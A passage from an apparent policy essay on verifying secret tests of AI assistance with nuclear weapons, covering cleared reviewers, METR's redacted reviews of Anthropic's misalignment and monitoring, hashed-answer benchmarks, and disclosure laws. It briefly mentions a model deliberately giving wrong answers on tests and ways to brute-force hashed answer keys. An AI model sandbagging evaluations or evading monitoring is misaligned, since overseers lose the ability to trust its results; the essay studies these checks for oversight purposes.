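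Secrecy also keeps other evaluators from learning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Cotra is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Nuclear testers have an advantage because weapons designers know the right answers. But they still have to decide how much help is too much and how many conversations make a thorough test, and other evaluators can't learn from choices that NNSA doesn't publish.

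Anthropic has publicly defended the secrecy only by saying that nuclear information is sensitive. A fuller argument is that published results could help someone misuse a model. Scores by topic would show which of its answers to believe, and an announcement that the safeguards failed against a certain kind of request would show how to ask. A company can fix a model that it runs itself, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

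In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) makes a related argument about tests of dangerous knowledge in general. Publishing the questions with their correct answers would give everyone a compendium on a subject "better left undiscussed". Even the questions alone could do harm by drawing attention to a topic. Bricman cites a report on al-Qaeda's files, according to which the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make.

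This is a strong reason to hide questions, answers and scores by topic, but a weak reason to hide basic facts such as the number of testers. It is harder to decide whether to hide an overall verdict. Announcing that a model gives meaningful help is dangerous while the model is still on sale, because it tells a would-be bomb-maker which product to use. The announcement is much less dangerous if the developer has decided not to release the model, which is also when the public would most want to know why.

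### Independent reviewers with clearances

A second group of cleared experts could check the first group's work, which is one answer to Stephenson's worry about trust. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed this for the government's hacking tests.

Under the executive order, several departments write secret benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed them. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to selected "trusted partners". Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also can't check whether the agencies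 treat every company alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, institutions that universities or non-profits usually run and the government pays for. The memo names four with experience of classified computing work: centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The full text, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, sets out five steps:

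1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns a centre to test it.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated, secure environment and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsoring agency a classified report with its methods, its results and the model's limitations. For each standard, the verdict is "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
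5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. If that number of evaluations continued after the first year, each would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million. Liu also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, after taking public comments. Firms would have to show, among other things, that they protect critical infrastructure and can keep the models secure.

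The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because testers who could not settle the question would not have to either raise an alarm or give reassurance. The final report would also have to explain how they reached their verdict, which would make errors easier to find. But the report would be classified, so only people with clearances could verify the evidence. Everyone else would have to trust two institutions instead of one, even though the memo's summary warns against accepting AI's effects on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

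The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work. Liu accepts that the centres "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current plan.

None of this was written for nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and Liu chose the four centres for their work on computing. A second opinion on nuclear answers would be harder to find, because many of the people qualified to give one work for NNSA or its laboratories. Even the Los Alamos designers qualified to challenge the Livermore experiment's result worked for the same government programme.

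The problems a second group could find depend on the kind of review it does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. A confirmatory reviewer could have spotted the unreachable fivefold threshold in Anthropic's biological trial by reading the test plan. A reviewer would probably have to write new questions to discover that the testers had missed a whole topic.

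The nuclear field already has a cleared reviewer of AI companies in NNSA, which is independent of Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or on assessors they select. NNSA is a partial exception, since Anthropic chose to work with it but did not produce the results. However, there is no public sign that anyone independent has reviewed NNSA's own tests.

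### Summaries that admit what is missing

A reviewer can also help people without clearances by publishing a summary of the method, the conclusion, their confidence in it and the role of the hidden evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this several times with confidential material from AI companies. Those reviews covered the models' behaviour and their effect on research, not nuclear weapons.

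*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which included examples missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards or training were good enough. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

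METR's reasons for agreeing with the "low" rating were the most useful part of its review. Safety that depends on good monitoring might outlast safety that depends on limited ability, which disappears as models improve. The reasons behind a nuclear verdict would matter too, because "no serious concern" is reassuring for longer if the testers think a model can't help than if they think it merely refuses to.

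The hidden evidence also made Anthropic look worse. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it is worth remembering when a company chooses what to leave out. In tests of AI help with nuclear weapons, the government makes that choice. It has less to gain from making a company's product look good, but it may still want to hide flaws in its own tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues had limited independence. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, so METR could tell the public which way the withheld examples had moved its opinion without publishing them.

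For its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

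METR could still disagree in public under this arrangement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an NNSA tester and an Anthropic manager disagreed about a nuclear threshold, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

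Nuclear evaluators may benefit most from copying METR's short redaction statement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can rely on the published reasoning there much more than in the November assessment, although they know this only because METR told them in both cases.

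A summary like this would let readers judge how thoroughly the testers had looked, and it would commit the testers to claims that a cleared inspector or a congressional committee could later check. It would not prove that a secret nuclear result was right, and the questions, the answers and most of the reasons for the verdict would stay hidden. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it the right to disclose that redactions exist and whether they matter. Nuclear testers lack that right, and the Department of Energy could decide that even this much about a classified test was too revealing.

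For radiological weapons, GAO's public reports on its covert purchases are already summaries of this kind. NNSA shares the summary of its tests of AI help with nuclear weapons only with Anthropic.

### Checking answers without publishing them

Bricman's *Hashmarks* proposal would let people test a model themselves without receiving the answer key. It relies on hashing, which websites use to protect passwords. A hash function turns any text into a code. The same text always gives the same code, but it is impractical to work backwards from the code to the text.

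Experts on a sensitive subject each write questions and answers, then hash the answers. An organiser sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The organiser keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and for which their hashed answers match, so it can check the quality of the answer key without reading it. It then publishes the questions in plain text with the hashed answers. Developers can put the questions to a model, hash its answers and compare them with the published hashes.

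The method works only for short, exact answers, since changing one character produces a different code. It can't grade a plan, a long explanation or a model's skill as a tutor. The answers must also be hard to guess. Anyone could hash both possible answers to a yes-or-no question and see which one matched. Multiple-choice questions like OpenAI's nuclear ones would have the same weakness.

Bricman proposes using a deliberately slow hash function, so that checking one guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Checking 10,000 guesses would take about a week. That would discourage a casual attacker but not one with thousands of processors, and a language model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first. Bricman acknowledges this and aims only to make the search require much more computation.

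Another possible protection is to mix the sensitive questions with many less important ones, so that attackers waste their effort. But this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could answer all of those correctly and still score only 10%.

The public would still have to trust the developer, which could run the test and lie about the score. Bricman hopes that cryptography will one day let a company prove that it ran a particular model on the right questions. A model might also give wrong answers on purpose, and hashing can't detect that.

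Nuclear secrecy law adds a more basic limit. Anyone who guessed an answer correctly would see the codes match and know that the experts agreed. The Department of Energy forbids its cleared staff to give that kind of confirmation for Restricted Data. The questions would also be public, and a good set of them could be sensitive as a compilation. Hashmarks therefore suits subjects that are dangerous but not classified. Bricman's examples are bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, and none of the nuclear tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have described uses the method.

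| Approach | What it would verify | What it would still hide | Use in nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cleared reviewers | Whether the evidence supports the testers' verdict | The evidence and, in Liu's plan, the reviewers' report | NNSA tested Claude, but there is no public sign that anyone reviewed NNSA |
| Unclassified summary | Little directly, but readers could judge the method and the testers' confidence | Questions, answers and most of the reasons | GAO's purchases of radioactive material; no public summary of NNSA's results |
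| Hashmarks | Whether a model gives exact answers that experts agree on | The answers, from anyone who can't guess them | None known |

### What the disclosure rules require

Four recent sets of rules are meant to make AI developers more open about severe risks. Two are laws passed by California and New York. Companies can choose whether to sign the other two, the EU's code of practice and the accord that the White House announced on September 29, 2026.

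| Rules | Nuclear risk | Outside review | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any | Allowed for trade secrets, public safety, national security and legal reasons; the developer must describe and justify it as far as it can |
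| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Covers the same four kinds of weapon | No compulsory audit | Allowed on similar grounds |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories must assess the four kinds of weapon as one risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Public summaries may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| White House accord | No nuclear task among the deadlines announced in December | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Nothing among those deadlines |

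SB 53 excludes risks from information that is public in a "substantially similar form" somewhere other than an AI model. This is sensible because a model that repeats a textbook adds little. But a developer may not be able to tell whether the exclusion applies. A clear answer that combines facts scattered across 50 books is arguably not in a similar form to the books, and it might take a cleared expert to know whether the combination matters. The exclusion could also remove much of the radiological risk from the law's scope, since most of the relevant knowledge is public.

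California's redaction rule resembles METR's practice because a company that redacts information must tell readers what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The company must also keep the original for five years. The rule would help if Anthropic had NNSA's full results and left them out of a report, but those records are in a federal system that state law doesn't reach.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improve or competition grows. The law has probably helped keep nuclear risk in companies' compliance documents, but it can't show whether their nuclear tests are any good. Anthropic has also proposed a federal version that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework. That would be useful, but a company could satisfy such a law by truthfully reporting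 "the government tested our model" without telling anyone what the government found.

The EU code goes further by calling for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when a company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception clearly fits nuclear weapons, because the best-qualified people can't discuss their findings with the company that would hire them. The exception is reasonable, since companies can't hire people who aren't allowed to work for them, but it may apply most often where outside review would be most valuable.

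The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company sent its model to NNSA, read the guidance it received and followed it. To check the test itself, the auditor would need the same access as a cleared government tester, and an AI company can't grant that access.
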